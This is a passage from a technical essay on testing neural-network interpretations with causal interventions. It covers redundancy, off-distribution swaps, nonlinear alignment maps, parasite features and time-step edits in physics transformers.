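Suppose the network stores the distance in two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and we swap only $h_1$, from 1 to 2. If the later layers average the two units, they compute the acceleration for a distance of 1.5, which is $3/2.25 \approx 1.33$. If they use the smaller of the two, the acceleration stays the same. But if we instead swap $h_1$ from 2 to 1, the smaller value becomes 1 and the acceleration rises to the correct answer. An experimenter who only swapped from 2 to 1 would then miss the second copy, so it makes sense to test every pair in both directions.

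A correct result after a swap is already some evidence against active copies, because everything outside the subspace still came from the base. Any other copy of the old distance evidently didn't affect that prediction.

Redundancy is also a practical problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which features or groups of components were redundant, or had too many combined effects to test one by one.

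Networks can also compensate when an experimenter ablates, or removes, a component. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024) that suggests language models do this. It therefore treats a small loss of accuracy after ablation as strong evidence that a component is unused, but not as proof. If a second pathway becomes active only when the first is missing, ablating either one alone has little effect, even though the network was using the first.

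Removing larger subspaces makes copies less likely to survive. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that process nested brackets. Probes recovered the nesting depth and a measure of distance between brackets, but removing the directions the probes found had little effect, in tests that removed up to 64 dimensions. But copying activations from an uncorrupted run into a corrupted one completely restored the behaviour once the copied activations included those from the first layer's attention, the operation that moves information between items in the sequence. This makes the negative result more convincing, because it shows that interventions in the right place could affect the behaviour.

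*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effects should hold for new examples. This is a good standard, but a network that compensates for the ablation would fail that test even if it normally used the variable.

### States the network never reaches

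Swapping part of a layer can produce activations that no input would produce. Suppose a network stores an angle as its cosine and sine. The base angle is 90°, stored as $(0, 1)$, and the source angle is 0°, stored as $(1, 0)$. If we copy only the first coordinate from the source into the base, we get $(1, 1)$, which isn't the cosine and sine of any angle. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive swaps of single coordinates produce such states for almost any shape of the natural activations, except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention, including the boundless version of the subspace search, and all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

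This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which it is misleading. The network assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. They took a class B input with a score of 0 and shifted its activations by the average difference between the classes. The score rose to 0.5, as it should if the shift captured what distinguishes the classes. However, the entire increase came from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the intervention produced the right answer through a route the network never normally uses.

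The distance swap carries the same risk. A displacement of length 1 and a distance of 2 never occur together, so the swap puts a network that stores both into a contradictory state. To check the result, we can simulate a mass of 3 at a distance of 2, in the base's direction, and run the network on that case. If the swap worked as intended, the edited activations should resemble the ones from this run, at least along the activation directions that affect the output.

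Grant and colleagues build a similar comparison into the search. They add a loss term that pulls the edited activations toward the average of natural activations with the desired variable values. In a synthetic classification task, training with this loss instead of the usual one reduced the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and swap accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also worked better on classes outside the training set. They acknowledge that being closer to the natural distribution doesn't rule out an active hidden route.

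### Maps that match almost any algorithm

The subspace search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map from activations to variables, which can make the test too easy to pass.

Suppose a network stores only the position $q$ and momentum $p$ of the mass on a spring, with the mass and spring constant both equal to 1. We can also describe each state by its energy $E = \tfrac12(q^2+p^2)$ and its phase, the angle of the point $(q, p)$ as seen from the origin. This map is invertible except at the state of rest. The base is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with energy 0.5, and the source is $(2, 0)$, with energy 2. If we convert both states to energy and phase, swap the energies and convert back, the edited base is $(1.2, 1.6)$. This is an ordinary state with the base's phase and the source's energy, so an accurate network predicts its motion correctly.

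If we swap energy values through a nonlinear map, every swap will succeed in any accurate network that stores the state, even if the network never calculates energy, because the map calculates it. Liao and Cao's linear swaps of a pendulum's energy had no systematic effect, but a test with a nonlinear map could have made any such network appear to use energy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

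1. The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that we could number them one by one.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute from them what the algorithm would output after a swap, then select activations that produce that output. The countability assumption excludes exact real-valued positions, but it holds for the finite set of numbers a computer can store.

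The paper's experiments suggest that training can find such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation (equal or unequal). With a nonlinear map, swaps in a randomly initialised network matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time. Another task was to name the person who receives something in a sentence. Random language models with 31 to 410 million parameters gave near-perfect matches, although they couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

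The search didn't succeed for every algorithm, though. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map for the hypothesis that the network copies its first input and computes the answer from the copy. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

### Restricting the map

A natural response is to allow only linear maps. In the language models, linear maps became more accurate during training as the models' own performance improved, which is what we would want from a test of learned behaviour. The most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason. A network may also store some variables nonlinearly, and a test restricted to linear maps can miss them. Without the restriction, a map can match a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues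 call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

We could also restrict the map by testing it on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also emphasises generalisation, and treats their theorem as a stronger version of an old philosophical argument that nearly any physical system can be said to carry out any computation. For the distance swap, we could train the map on distances from 1 to 3 and test it on distances from 3 to 5, or with masses outside the training range.

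Testing on new data rules out maps that memorise particular inputs. The conversion between $(q, p)$ and energy and phase in the energy example would still pass, because it is correct for every moving spring. To exclude it, we also have to check how much of the calculation the map performs.

Even linear maps can create a false match. The small network described earlier has hidden units $h_1 = a$ for a ball's height and $h_2 = c$ for its colour, but it ignores $h_2$ and outputs $3h_1$. Suppose the base has activations $(2, 0)$ and the source has $(2, 4)$, so the balls differ only in colour. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ changes the base's activations to $(4, 2)$ and raises the output from 6 to 12. The swap converts a difference in colour into a difference in height, so colour appears to affect the output. The check for unreachable states wouldn't detect this,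 since $(4, 2)$ represents an ordinary ball.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the distances between activations meet certain conditions. Pure rotations can also produce one, under stricter conditions.

They found parasite features in pretrained language models too. In one experiment, swapping the gender of a sentence's subject changed whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, though gender doesn't affect verb number in English. In another, they looked for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. Swaps in a two-dimensional subspace changed the tens digit as a carry should. But removing the subspace reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces.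 The difference is somewhat larger than the 0.13-point spread reported for random subspaces, so the subspace may have a slight role, but the model doesn't need it for most carries.

A more detailed check helped identify the problem. It involved moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recording the output at each. For the grammatical number of the subject, which is a genuine feature, the activations from natural inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs. For the parasite features, one direction separated the inputs, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the output.

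Some researchers would not reject every such result. Makelov and colleagues used the term "illusion" for a swap that combines a direction with no effect on the output and another that normally stays inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. This is a fair objection to rejecting a subspace on its geometry alone. In the ball example, however, we can edit each unit separately and see that the part carrying colour has no effect.

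### Changing the time step inside a transformer

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, intervened in this way on small transformers trained on the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. Each transformer received a sequence of positions and velocities and had to predict the next pair. The frequency $\omega$ and the time step $\Delta t$ varied between sequences, so the transformer had to infer how the state changes from one step to the next.

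The exact rule multiplies the current state by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ v_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

Kantamneni and colleagues call this the matrix exponential method. They compared it with two approximate methods that use other combinations of $\omega$ and $\Delta t$. For each method, they fitted a linear function that predicts one of the network's hidden states from the method's matrix, the reverse of an ordinary probe. Then they replaced the hidden state with this prediction and ran the rest of the network.

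With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than a baseline that always guesses the average. With each of the other methods, only 11 did, and the errors were about ten times larger. This replacement is a stronger test than swapping one direction, because it discards everything in the hidden state that the matrix can't account for. But it doesn't cover the whole network, because information from earlier layers can usually bypass a single layer's output. Beating the average is also a weak test for networks that normally predict very accurately.

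Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the time step in the matrix before rebuilding the hidden state. Suppose $\omega = 1$, $\Delta t = \pi/2$, and the mass is at position 1 with zero velocity. The correct next state is $(0, -1)$. If we double the time step inside the network, it should predict $(-1, 0)$, although its input hasn't changed. The networks' predictions followed such edits best when the edits used the matrix exponential, and editing the frequency gave similar results. This is direct evidence that the networks use something equivalent to these physical parameters.

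The evidence for the particular method is weaker. Apart from special values, each of the three matrices determines $\omega$ and $\Delta t$, and therefore the other two matrices, so a sufficiently flexible map would have allowed the same replacements with all three. The comparison favours the matrix exponential because its entries are related more linearly to the hidden states, so the conclusion depends on the restriction to linear maps. Kantamneni and colleagues also state that the networks may use other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

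Their results for other tasks were mixed. In a simpler task, the networks had to infer a constant $w$ from examples of $y = wx$ and apply it to a new $x$. When the experimenters tried to set $w$ to 0.5 internally, the edit worked in 4 of 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. In some of the partial cases, the outputs corresponded to both 0.5 and −0.5, which makes sense if the network had stored $w^2$. For springs with friction, the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 78% without friction. The summary of results gives no intervention score for springs with friction.

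An intervention should also affect the right part of a prediction. *PhysSAE* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in physics-informed networks, which are trained partly to satisfy a known differential equation. The method splits a hidden layer's activations into many directions, removes one, and measures how much of the resulting change falls inside a chosen region of space and time. If a direction represents a shock wave, for instance, removing it should change the solution mainly near the shock.

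### The same tests for SciNet and graph networks

The evidence that SciNet's latents match the spring's parameters, and that graph-network messages match forces, is also largely correlational. If we require interventions before accepting that a transformer uses force, we should require them for these networks too, except where the structure already determines the result.

A graph network's structure doesn't guarantee that its messages resemble forces. Replacing a message with the one its sender would send from twice the distance has the same effect on the receiver as moving the sender to that distance. Any accurate network passes this test, including those whose long messages didn't resemble forces.

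A more informative test is to multiply a message by ¼. If the message is a force, its contribution to the acceleration should fall to a quarter. The earlier network, whose messages were $(x, x^2)$ for bodies at distances of 1 and 3, fails this test even though it computed the correct net force, 1.11, from their sums. Multiplying the nearer body's message by ¼ gives sums of 3.25 and 9.25, and the network's formula then returns a force of about 21.5. If the messages had been forces, the result would have been $0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36$. Two related tests are replacing the messages with a fitted formula and Greydanus and colleagues' edit of the pendulum's energy.

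For SciNet, we could raise only the stiffness latent and compare the decoder's answers with the motion of a stiffer spring. If the latent is independent of damping, and the training data covered that combination of stiffness and damping, the edited state resembles those in training. The decoder's known accuracy then implies that the test will succeed. The plots and the structure together therefore support a causal conclusion that neither supports alone.

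### Whether interventions are enough

Interventions are arguably enough. They directly test whether a network uses distance, whereas with a narrow layer we can't know this unless we also find out what the layer holds. Despite the problems they found, Grant and colleagues think that large enough sets of test interventions can meet the needs of many practical projects.

The argument against substituting tests for a structural guarantee is that no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. Grant and colleagues describe edits that have no visible effect in one context but change the output in another. They say that detecting all such edits would require testing every context, which is infeasible. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under matching interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. Structure does settle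 some of these questions for all inputs, including untested ones.

Well-controlled interventions can show that a transformer uses distance in the situations tested, but they can't show that it uses nothing else or that it would use distance the same way elsewhere. To get closer to a bottleneck, an experimenter could extend the replacement that Kantamneni and colleagues performed. She would replace all the activations at one point in the network, covering every path through it, with a simple function of the proposed variables, without retraining the rest. If the predictions stayed accurate, and changed correctly when she edited each variable, those variables would be sufficient for the network's predictions on the inputs she tried.
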